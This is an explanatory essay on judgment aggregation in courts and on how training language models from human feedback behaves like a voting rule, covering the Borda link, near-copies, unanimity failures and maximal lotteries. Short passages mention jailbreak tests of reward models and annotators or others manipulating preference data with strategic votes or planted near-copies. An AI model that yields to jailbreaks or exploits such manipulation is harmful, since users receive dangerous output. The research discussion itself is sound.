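A court often has to answer several connected questions before it can reach a verdict. May's theorem supports majority voting on questions with two possible answers, but only when each question is considered separately. When the answers to some questions settle the answer to another, the majority's answers can contradict each other even though each voter's answers are consistent.

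### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to his own findings. Yet different majorities find that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he isn't liable. Only Judge 1 accepts both premises, so the others outvote him on liability.

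The court can avoid the contradiction in two obvious ways. It can vote on the premises and derive the verdict from the results (the premise-based procedure), in which case the defendant loses, or it can vote only on the verdict (the conclusion-based procedure), in which case he wins.

The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson seems to have noticed a problem of this kind in 1837, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. The modern discussion began with *Unpacking the Court*, by two American law professors, Kornhauser and Sager (1986). In their example, a convicted man appeals on two grounds, that his confession was coerced and that the court chose his jury improperly. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, although two of the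 three judges think the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager thought it unfair to uphold the conviction, but they saw an argument for voting issue by issue, because it helps a court develop a clear and coherent rule about, say, coerced confessions. They later used the contract case and named the problem the doctrinal paradox.

The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that any group that gives reasons for its decisions can face the same problem, which he called the discursive dilemma. In one of his examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one. The premise-based procedure then commits the group to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

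### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem is about groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, such as "the contract was valid" and "the defendant breached it", as well as the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. It sets three conditions for a rule that turns their answers into the group's answers:

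- The rule works for every combination of individual answers, provided that each person's own answers are rational (universal domain).
- It treats all the people alike (anonymity).
- The group's answer on each proposition depends only on the individual answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition (systematicity).

The group's answers must also be rational, meaning that the group accepts each proposition or its negation but not both, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all these requirements.

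The proof starts from the fact that anonymity and systematicity together make only the number of supporters count. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither. In the contract case, "valid", "breached" and "not both" have two supporters each. The group contradicts itself if it accepts all three, and also if it accepts none, because it then has to accept "not valid", "not breached" and "both". The argument extends to any larger odd number of people if we add them in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, because each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. With an even number of people, half can accept "both" while the other half accept "not both", and the group must then accept the two propositions together or neither.

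List and Pettit (2004) compare this result with Arrow's theorem. Neither result follows directly from the other. Systematicity is stronger than Arrow's independence condition because it also requires the rule to treat all propositions alike, and anonymity is stronger than the requirement that there be no dictator.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List later replaced systematicity with a plain independence condition, and required the group to accept anything that all its members accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that only a dictatorship meets the conditions when the propositions are connected closely enough, as in the contract case. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is then a special case of this result, because a ranking is a set of connected judgements. The majority cycle on the 19 ballots is an inconsistent set of such judgements, since "better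 than" cannot be circular.

### Ways out

Groups do manage to reach consistent decisions, but each way of doing so gives up one of the theorem's requirements.

Voting on the premises gives up systematicity, because the votes on the conclusion no longer count. As the pay example shows, it can override even a unanimous view on the conclusion. It also gives judges who care mainly about the verdict a reason to misreport their views on the premises. Judge 2 believes that the contract was valid and that the defendant shouldn't lose. If he votes "not valid", the majority finds the contract invalid by two votes to one and the defendant wins. Under the conclusion-based procedure he would have no reason to lie.

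A group that votes only on the conclusion does not settle the premises. A court that votes this way can decide the case, but it cannot say why the defendant won, so later courts learn little from the decision.

Lawyers disagree about which procedure judges should use. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggest a "metavote", in which the judges discuss questions such as whether the outcome or its rationale matters more, and then vote on the method. Rogers (1996), in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, objects to the metavote and to a stronger proposal by David Post and Steven Salop, under which a judge must always vote against her own view of a case if most of her colleagues reject an essential step in her reasoning. The metavote may also just repeat the vote on liability. If the three judges in the contract case already know each other's views, Judges 2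 and 3 can get the verdict they want by choosing the conclusion-based procedure.

A group can also avoid contradictions by requiring more than a majority. List and Pettit report that a group judging k propositions, not counting negations separately, never contradicts itself if it accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do. The contract case has three propositions, so a jury of 12 would need nine votes for each answer. At most three jurors then disagree with any accepted answer, so at most nine disagree with at least one of the three. At least three jurors therefore hold all the accepted answers. Each of those jurors is consistent, so the accepted answers are too.

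The drawback is that the group may have no answer to some questions. Three judges would have to be unanimous, so in the contract case they would decide nothing. Even when nine of twelve jurors find a valid contract and nine find a breach, as few as six may accept both. The jury then either fails to draw the conclusion that follows from its two findings or adopts it when only half its members believe it.

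A group can guarantee an answer to every question by voting on them in a fixed order and letting earlier answers constrain later ones. But the order affects the result, as it did when the 19 voters compared options two at a time. If the court in the contract case votes on liability first and the contract's validity second, it finds that the defendant isn't liable and that the contract was valid. It must then find that he didn't breach the contract, although two judges think he did. It finds him liable only if it votes on liability last.

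The questions may have no natural order, because what one person treats as a premise another may treat as a conclusion. Sometimes a group decides them in the order they come up. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it discusses other spending in September, it has to accept what those decisions imply or revise one of them.

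Another approach chooses the consistent set of answers nearest to the votes, meaning the set that matches the most individual answers. Kemeny's rule does the same for rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia connects such "distance-based" rules with belief merging, a branch of computer science that combines conflicting databases or sensor readings. Suppose that five of 12 jurors accept both premises, three accept only the contract and four accept only the breach. The majorities are 8–4 for a valid contract, 9–3 for a breach and 7–5 against liability. The set "valid, breached, liable" matches 22 of the 36 individual answers, more than any other consistent set, so the rule overrides the weakest majority and finds the defendant liable.

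The contract case produces a tie, because three sets of answers each agree with five of the nine votes. If the court asked about liability twice in different words, the two tied sets in which the defendant isn't liable would each agree with seven of the twelve votes, and the set in which he is liable would agree with six. Repeating a question can therefore change the verdict, much as adding clones can change the winner of a Borda count. The rule also violates independence, since the group's answer about the breach may depend on how people voted about the contract.

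List and Pettit discuss two more possibilities. A group can let one person settle contradictions, which gives up anonymity. Or its members' opinions may happen to fit a pattern that makes the majority's answers consistent. This happens when an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The majority's answers then match the middle person's, so they are consistent. This resembles Black's result about single-peaked preferences. Discussion might bring a group closer to such a pattern, but the group can't rely on that when choosing a rule.

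### Which procedure finds the right verdict

If the questions have correct answers, we can compare how likely each procedure is to find them. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, adapt Condorcet's jury theorem to do this. Suppose that each premise is true half the time, that each judge has a 60% chance of being right about each premise, and that everything is independent. A majority of three judges is right about any one premise 64.8% of the time, and so about both premises 42% of the time (0.648 × 0.648). A single judge is right about both 36% of the time, and at least two of the three judges are right about both 30% of the time.

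If the defendant is liable, the premise-based procedure finds him liable 42% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 30%. If he isn't liable, the conclusion-based procedure is right more often, because a judge votes "liable" only if she accepts both premises, so her mistakes tend to favour the defendant. When one premise is false, the conclusion-based procedure is right 85% of the time, against 77% for the premise-based one. When both are false, it is right 93% of the time, against 88%. Because the defendant is liable in only a quarter of cases, the conclusion-based procedure is right slightly more often overall.

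The table gives the results of the same calculation for other groups. A group is right for the right reasons if a majority is right about each premise or, under the conclusion-based procedure, if a majority of members are right about both premises.

| Judges | Competence | Right verdict: premises | Right verdict: conclusion | For the right reasons: premises | For the right reasons: conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
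| 3 | 0.6 | 71% | 73% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 90% | 89% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | 0.6 | 98% | 75% | 96% | 0.2% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the premise-based procedure is always better at being right for the right reasons. Whenever a majority of people are right about both premises, a majority is right about each one, but each premise can have a majority that is right about it without most people being right about both. The conclusion-based procedure can be better at reaching the right verdict for whatever reasons, and it tends to be when there are few voters, when they are not very competent or when the premises are seldom true. With three judges of competence 0.8 and premises that are each true one time in five, it reaches the right verdict 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the premise-based procedure.

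The conclusion-based procedure can fail badly in a large group. With 101 voters of competence 0.6, only about 36% get both premises right, so the majority almost always finds a liable defendant not liable. Each person is right about both premises more than half the time only if their competence is above the square root of 0.5, or about 0.707 (List 2001, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*). If both premises are true and competence lies between 0.5 and 0.707, the doctrinal paradox becomes almost certain as the group grows. With five premises, the threshold rises to about 0.87.

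List also calculates how often the paradox occurs when nothing is assumed about competence. If people are equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither, the majority verdicts of three judges are inconsistent 9.4% of the time, and the rate approaches 25% in large groups. But if the probability of accepting both rises to 26% and that of accepting neither falls to 24%, the rate reaches 61% with 1,501 people and approaches 100% as the group grows further. Other small changes make the rate approach zero in large groups. List suggests that the paradox is more likely than a majority cycle, though his figures depend on people judging independently.

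Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, finds no clear-cut solution in the legal literature. He thinks this casts doubt on the belief that panels are wiser than single judges, for whom the two procedures always agree. The calculation only partly supports him. A single judge of competence 0.6 would reach the right verdict 68% of the time, less often than three judges do under either procedure. But she would be right for the right reasons 36% of the time, more often than three judges who vote only on the conclusion.

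The best procedure also depends on which mistakes are worse. In a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove every part of the charge, the conclusion-based procedure's bias towards "not liable" protects innocent people. The bias is harder to justify in a contract dispute, where a wrong verdict harms one side or the other.

### General and special verdicts

Courts face this choice when they decide what to ask a jury. In a general verdict, the jury announces only who wins, or whether the defendant is guilty. In a special verdict, the jury answers written questions about the facts, and the judge applies the law to the answers. A general verdict therefore works like the conclusion-based procedure and a special verdict like the premise-based one.

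American federal courts also allow juries in civil cases to give a general verdict and answer written questions. If the answers are consistent with each other but contradict the verdict, the judge must follow the answers, send the jury back to reconsider or order a new trial.

A unanimity rule removes the contradiction, because an answer that all the jurors accept is part of each juror's own consistent view. But the outcome still depends on the form of the verdict. Suppose a plaintiff must prove all three parts of a claim, and a different four of the 12 jurors reject each part. All 12 think the plaintiff should lose, so they can give a unanimous general verdict for the defendant. If they have to answer the three questions separately and unanimously, they deadlock on every one. If a majority is enough on each question, each part passes by eight votes to four and the plaintiff wins, although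 no juror thinks he should.

A special verdict makes mistakes easier to find. If a judge misstated the law on one question, an appeal court can see whether the jury's answer to that question affected the result, which a general verdict would not show. Bovens and Rabinowicz similarly argue that people in a democracy can challenge a decision more easily when the group has publicly endorsed its premises. The same openness would help people challenge principles that the public chooses for an AI model, although voters who approve each principle separately may choose principles that conflict.

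However, a general verdict leaves more power with the jury. Jurors who think a law unjust can acquit without explaining themselves, while under a special verdict they might have to give a false answer about the facts to acquit. This is one reason American criminal courts mostly use general verdicts.

Special verdicts also give influence to whoever writes the questions. Suppose a third of the jurors deny only that there was an offer, another third deny only that there was an acceptance, and the rest accept both. Asked whether the parties made an agreement, the jurors say no by two to one. Asked about the offer and the acceptance separately, they say yes to each by two to one, and the judge must conclude that there was an agreement.

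## How training on human feedback works as a vote

Developers who train a language model on human feedback also combine many people's judgements into one result. They usually ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better. Under ideal conditions, the calculation that combines the answers ranks the responses exactly as a Borda count would, even though nobody counts ballots.

### From choices to behaviour

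A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt, some useful and some harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the better ones more likely:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. People find this easier than ranking many responses or writing a model answer themselves.
2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score.
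3. They then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Under this model, the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r stands for the score. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

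Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the total loss, where the loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to that choice. When the scores give a response a 73% chance of being picked, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked it and 1.31 if the annotator picked the other one.

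The third step changes the policy, which is the model's probability of giving each possible response. Developers train the model to get high scores, but subtract a penalty for moving far from the original policy. Halpern and colleagues explain that if this step worked perfectly, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the scores affect the policy.

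The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between annotators as error. It assumes that they are all judging the same underlying quality, and that they err more often when two responses are nearly equal in it. Condorcet assumed much the same about voters, but took them to be equally likely to err on every pair. If annotators want different things, the model still combines their preferences into one set of scores, in a way that the developers may not have chosen.

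### The Borda order

Suppose that the 19 voters are annotators, that A, B and C are three responses to one prompt, and that every annotator compares all three pairs. The best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.14 for C and 0.50 for B. (A's score can be set at 0 because only the gaps matter.)

| Choice | Actual share of annotators | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 53% | 38% |
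| B over C | 74% | 59% |
| C over A | 68% | 54% |

The annotators' choices form a majority cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce, because scores always put the responses in order. The fitted scores rank the responses B, C, A, as do their Borda totals (23, 18 and 16). The scores imply that most annotators prefer B to A, although 10 of the 19 prefer A.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the two orders always match if the training data cover every pair equally and the reward model can give each response any score at all. Consider what happens to the loss when r(y) rises slightly. On the comparisons between y and z, the loss changes in proportion to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z), the predicted share of choices for y minus the actual share. When the loss is at its minimum, these differences must add up to zero over all the other responses, because otherwise a small change in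 r(y) would reduce the loss further. So for every response y,

Σ P(y over z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)), added up over every other response z.

The left side is y's Borda total divided by the number of annotators, which for B is 9/19 + 14/19, or 23/19. Adding one half to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself, extends the sum on the right to the full list of scores. The right side is then the same function of r(y) for every response y, and it increases with r(y). A response with a higher Borda total must therefore have a higher score.

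If every annotator prefers one response to all the others, no finite score is high enough for it. A small penalty on large scores keeps the score finite without changing the order of the responses.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the equation in a 1929 paper on calculating tournament results, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently. Lowell Bruce Anderson and three colleagues stated its link with Borda voting in 2009, in nearly the present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied that link to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything, such as an annotator's identity, that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model.

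They first tested the result on artificial data, in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. From 0.8 upwards, an option was worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half, depending on a hidden variable, so its average value was still its own number. The option 0.9 was therefore worth more on average than 0.79, but its Borda score was only 0.50, compared with 0.89 for 0.79. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores instead of the average values.

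Their second experiment used real comparisons that Anthropic had collected, half of them about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
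|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's training data did not show which question each annotator had answered, so a harmful response could still score well if it was very helpful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each response. Ranking responses by the bottom of that range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while agreement about helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. This is weaker evidence for the Borda result than the artificial data, because any rule that merges two criteria into one score would produce some compromise between them.

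Developers can change the voting rule without noticing. Many collect several people's choices for each pair of responses and keep only the majority choice, treating the rest as noise. The share of people preferring a response in each pair then becomes 0 or 1, and the response's total is the number of one-to-one contests it wins, so training ranks the responses by Copeland's rule. In the earlier profile, ten people vote A-B-C and nine vote B-C-A. Training on all their choices gives B the highest score, because B wins the Borda count, but training on majority labels puts A first, because A beats both B and C by 10 to 9.

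Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can choose C over B, even if they prefer B. One annotator doing this a few times will hardly affect a large dataset, but a coordinated group might.

### Near-copies

Reward models share the Borda count's weakness with clones. If the training data include two copies of C that all 19 annotators rank just below C, then C overtakes B by 56 points to 51. The same would happen in an election if C's supporters nominated two clones.

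Adding copies can change the winner even when annotators do not prefer the original to its copies. Suppose instead that the data also contain two copies of A, the response with the lowest total, and that annotators split evenly between A and each copy. If an even split counts as half a point per annotator for each version, C has 44 points, B has 41, and A and its copies have 35 each. C now wins, although nobody's opinion has changed, because it beats every version of A by 13 to 6, while B loses to every version by 9 to 10.

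Near-copies are rare in elections, where nominating a candidate takes some effort, but common in feedback data. Developers usually sample the responses from a language model, which tends to give the same few answers in different words, sometimes at a different length or with the points in another order. The number of versions of an answer therefore depends on how the developers sampled and filtered the responses. They can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to find. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) add in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that someone might also insert near-copies deliberately to manipulate the scores.

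They define a reward-learning method as robust if adding a response very similar to an existing one has two effects: the two similar responses get almost the same score, and no other score changes much. They prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense, and propose a repair that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions:

1. Represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses lie close together.
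2. Pick points in that space at random, and assign each one to the nearest response in the data. A response's weight is the share of points assigned to it.
3. Multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses.

If A, B and C each had a third of the space, adding two copies of A in the same place would leave A and the copies with a ninth each. Together they would count for as much as A did alone, and B would stay first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust if annotators' preferences change only gradually from one point to the next. They also tried it on responses to a single prompt, with language models instead of people as the annotators, which is more a demonstration than a test. Adding near-copies affected the standard method's scores significantly more than the weighted method's.

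The repair depends on how developers measure similarity. Two answers to a medical question may differ only in the word "not". If the measure puts them close together, the condition about gradual change fails, and the method treats opposite advice as near-duplicates. A strange response far from all the others gets a large weight just because it has no neighbours. Developers no longer have to find every duplicate, but they must decide which differences between responses matter, and that decision can affect which response wins.

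### Unanimous preferences

If everybody prefers response A to response B, A should get the higher score. The Borda count guarantees this. Anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to that response, so A gets at least as many points as B from comparisons with other responses, and it gets extra points from the direct comparison with B. But the guarantee assumes that the reward model can score each response separately. A real reward model has a limited number of parameters, and changing one to fit one comparison also changes the scores of many other responses.

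*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, can reverse a unanimous preference. In an example adapted from the paper, the features are detail and warmth. Two thirds of annotators value both equally, while the other third want as little detail as possible and do not care about warmth. Response X has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, Y has 1 of each, and Z has neither.

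Two thirds of annotators prefer X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z. The scores that best fit these choices are equally spaced, about 0.47 apart. Giving about 0.47 points for each unit of detail and nothing for warmth produces the same scores.

We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of X and Y have 0.01 units less detail. The copy of Z, called W, has 0.01 units less detail and 0.02 units more warmth. Everyone prefers W to Z, the first group because the gain in warmth is larger than the loss of detail, and the second because W has less detail. But the best fit barely changes, and now gives about 0.46 points per unit of detail and 0.02 per unit of warmth. W scores about −0.004 and Z scores 0, so the reward model ranks Z above W even though everyone prefers W.

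Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this as comparisons competing for influence over weights of limited size. When annotators disagree, a large score gap produces a high loss, because some annotators will have chosen the lower-scoring response. The disagreement therefore limits how large the model's weights can be. Within that limit, comparisons that are frequent, or that involve responses with very different features, influence the weights most. W and Z differ only a hundredth as much as X and Z do, so the unanimous choice has little influence.

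Unanimity can also fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores given by a polynomial of any fixed degree, and for scores from a simple neural network of any fixed width with limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of larger networks, including the transformers used in language models. Their example for polynomials of degree 2 has 8 responses, and the one for degree 10 has 112. These examples are constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often real reward models make this mistake. The proofs also hold the features fixed, whereas developers often train the features and the scores together.

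With many annotators, complete agreement on any pair of responses is unlikely. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more for methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparisons. They treat each principle as a voter. With two or three principles, one response may well be better than another on all of them, and a method that fails unanimity could then give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

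Training on majority labels does not fix this either. Ge and colleagues prove that the model then follows the majority's ranking whenever the majority choices form a consistent ranking that a linear model can produce. But they also prove that no linear method given only the winner of each majority contest can always respect unanimity, because the winners alone do not distinguish a one-vote win from a unanimous one.

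Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a modified version of Copeland's rule. Their method allows only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it puts first the one that wins the most one-to-one contests. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The method requires only the winner of each contest and the unanimous preferences, which developers could estimate from a sample. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result and do not claim that it would train better models.

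Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the usual loss and change the data. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other in feature space. If the arrows all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, a linear reward model always respects unanimous preferences, as long as at least two voters differ. This is because, with such data, turning the model's direction of preference towards a voter's always reduces the loss on that voter's choices. If the model contradicts a preference that all the voters share, it can be turned closer to all of them at once, so it isn't the best fit.

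Developers need to make the arrows the same length, because unanimity can still fail if the arrows cover all directions evenly but vary in length. Rescaling them is easy. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The theorem covers only linear models and a continuous spread of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many real comparisons would approximate that spread closely enough.

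Even with ideal data, the model may not follow the majority's ranking when there is one. Some researchers doubt that it should. If 51% of voters favour one direction and 49% another, following the majority would mean ignoring the 49% completely, and a small shift in numbers would reverse the ranking.

### Where the comparison with voting is weak

An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a prompt has an unlimited number of possible responses, and the reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. A response's Borda total depends only on how it ranks against the other responses in the data, so a different sample of responses could produce a different order even if the annotators and their opinions stayed the same.

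The scores also depend on which pairs annotators compare. The Borda result requires training to use all pairs equally often, or at least to draw both responses in a pair independently from the same source. If the 19 annotators compared A with B more than eight times as often as they compared the other pairs, A would get the highest score instead of B, because the many comparisons that A wins by 10 to 9 would outweigh the rest. Whoever selects the pairs therefore has some influence over the result, as a committee chair does when setting the order of votes.

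Each annotator also sees only a few pairs, so the data contain no complete ballots. The shares in the 19-ballot example could come from 19 people with consistent but conflicting rankings, or from people who all have the same doubts and choose partly at random. The reward model assigns the same scores in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average value to the annotators if the hidden influences act like random noise with the same distribution for every response, but the two orders may differ if people really disagree.

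Annotators also may not represent the public. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that runs a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers for feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for students from poorer families. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most customers but very harmful to the few who need the money. A more representative sample of students would help, but perhaps not enough, because pairwise choices do not record how much more the information matters to those who need it.

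Finally, an election picks one winner, whereas a language model's users get responses sampled from its policy. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C equal probabilities. With the fitted scores and β = 1, the ideal new policy gives B 43% of the time, C 30% and A 26%. With β = 10, it gives B 97% of the time and A less than 1%, although a majority of annotators prefer A to B. If the original model gave A 90% of the time and the others 5% each, then with β = 1 the new policy would still give A 87% of the time. B's probability would grow by the largest factor, but only to about 8%.

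Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model can therefore have good properties as a voting rule that the policy trained on it lacks. Strong training can concentrate the policy on a few high-scoring responses, which amplifies majority views and makes the model's answers less varied. Developers can adjust β to control how much of a minority's preferred behaviour survives, without collecting new judgements from annotators.

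## Other voting rules proposed for training on human feedback

Training on human feedback works much like a Borda count, but developers could use a different voting rule. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats annotators as voters and a model's outputs as candidates, so that Arrow's theorem applies. Any rule that meets the theorem's other conditions must then leave every decision to one annotator. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating all annotators equally.

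This goes further than Arrow's theorem. The Borda count and Copeland's method both treat annotators equally, and the theorem implies only that they must fail one of the other conditions. Both fail independence of irrelevant alternatives. Developers therefore have several defensible rules to choose from. Two companies whose annotators hold the same opinions could produce models that behave differently, and an auditor who didn't know their voting rules could not explain why. For this reason, Mishra wants developers to publish the rule in the model card, which describes how they built and tested a model. Mishra notes that companies such as OpenAI were not doing so in 2023.

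Mishra's second argument uses a theorem of Amartya Sen's about individual rights. Suppose that at least two people each have some pair of options that they alone should decide between. Sen proved that no rule can respect those rights for every possible profile and also reject any option when everybody prefers another. For example, suppose a shared chatbot can tell crude jokes to Ann, to Ben or to neither. Ann would like it to tell them to neither, but would rather hear them herself than let Ben enjoy them. Ben enjoys them, but would like it even more if Ann had to listen. Ann's right to decide for herself rules out telling them to Ann, since she prefers neither. Ben's right rules out telling them to neither, since he prefers hearing them. And both of them prefer Ann hearing the jokes to Ben hearing them, which rules out the last option. (Mishra's own example, in which two annotators rank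 three statements about a political party, doesn't contain the conflict, because one annotator's ranking meets all the requirements.)

The conflict arises only because Ann and Ben each have preferences about what the other hears. A developer could ignore those preferences and let each user adjust their own chatbot. Mishra similarly concludes that developers should build models for particular groups and purposes instead of one model aligned with everybody.

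In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) see some merit in separate models, which they compare to a dinner party splitting up between restaurants. But a government may want one system for all its citizens, and AI systems with different goals could conflict. They also draw a more hopeful lesson from Arrow's theorem. A group has to weaken independence to avoid dictators and vetoes, but it can then choose from many rules by comparing their other properties.

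They suggest three points at which developers could hold an explicit vote:

- Several annotators rank the same responses, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking.
- A model learns to predict how people with given characteristics would rate a response, and a rule combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample.
- The system simulates a vote among such people each time a user asks something, and gives the winning response.

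The first design requires several annotators for each prompt, so the same budget covers fewer prompts. The other two rely on predictions of what people would say. Conitzer and colleagues propose all three but report no experiments.

### Maximal lotteries

When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking of the responses has to contradict at least one majority. A maximal lottery instead gives each response a probability, which suits language models because they already pick responses partly at random. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn in 1984.

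The rule treats the choice as a game. Two players each pick a response without seeing the other's pick, and each player's payoff is the majority margin of their response over the other. On the 19 ballots, the payoffs to the first player are:

| First player's pick | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 7 | −9 | 0 |

A player who always picks the same response loses to an opponent who expects it, so the best strategy is a random mixture. The probabilities a, b and c must leave an opponent no winning reply:

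- Against A, the mixture's average payoff is 7c − b, so b = 7c.
- Against B, it is a − 9c, so a = 9c.
- Against C, it is 9b − 7a, which is then zero as well.

The probabilities add up to 1, so A gets 9/17 (53%), B 7/17 (41%) and C 1/17 (6%). In any cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

A gets the largest share even though it has the lowest Borda total and nine of the 19 people rank it last. The lottery's average Borda total is 19, the same as if all three responses were equally likely, while B's total is 23.

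If the ballots are judgements about which response is correct, giving A more than half the time is a fault, because on Condorcet's assumptions B is probably the best response and the model will often be wrong. If the ballots are preferences, the lottery is easier to defend. Whichever single response the model always gave, a majority would prefer another, but no response or mixture beats the lottery on average. The people who rank A last could still object to the lottery, but the ten who prefer A to B could also object if the model always gave B.

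The lottery can also make an option less likely to win when a voter ranks it higher. If the single C-B-A voter moves A above B, A beats B by 3 instead of 1, and A's probability falls from 53% to 47%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, accordingly list maximal lotteries as failing monotonicity. One voter can also have a much larger effect. If one of the C-A-B voters instead puts B above A, B becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability rises from 41% to 100%.

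Randomness is a particular problem when a possible response is dangerous, because a user can ask again. If C contained instructions for making a weapon, someone who asked 12 times would have a 52% chance of getting them at least once.

### Nash learning from human feedback

We can solve the game by hand with three responses, but a language model can produce far too many for that. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the same solution through training. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to another and, unlike scores, can represent a cycle. Training compares the language model's responses with those from versions of itself and makes the winning responses more likely. The aim is a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other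 policy.

A win rate of one half is the same as an average margin of zero, so the target is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, and show that it still holds when some annotators are indifferent, provided they choose at random. Annotators who tend to pick the first response would break that assumption, so developers should shuffle the order. The match is also exact only without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and in practice developers add one, as they do in RLHF.

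Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by training it to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated people for each experiment. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with a form of Nash learning.

| Simulated preferences | RLHF mostly answers | Nash learning mostly answers |
|---|---|---|
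| Two people prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
| The same people with green added: two vote red-green-blue, three vote blue-red-green | Red | Blue |
| Three people whose preferences form an even cycle | One arbitrary colour | Each colour about a third of the time |

The second row repeats the five earlier ballots on which the majority's first choice loses under the Borda count, with colours in place of letters. Adding green changed the RLHF result from blue to red, although nobody had changed their mind about red and blue.

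The results match the theory closely, but they come from simulated preferences, a single prompt and one-word answers. Training reached the lottery in this simple case, but the experiment did not test whether people would prefer the resulting model. The paper does not describe a deployed system trained this way.

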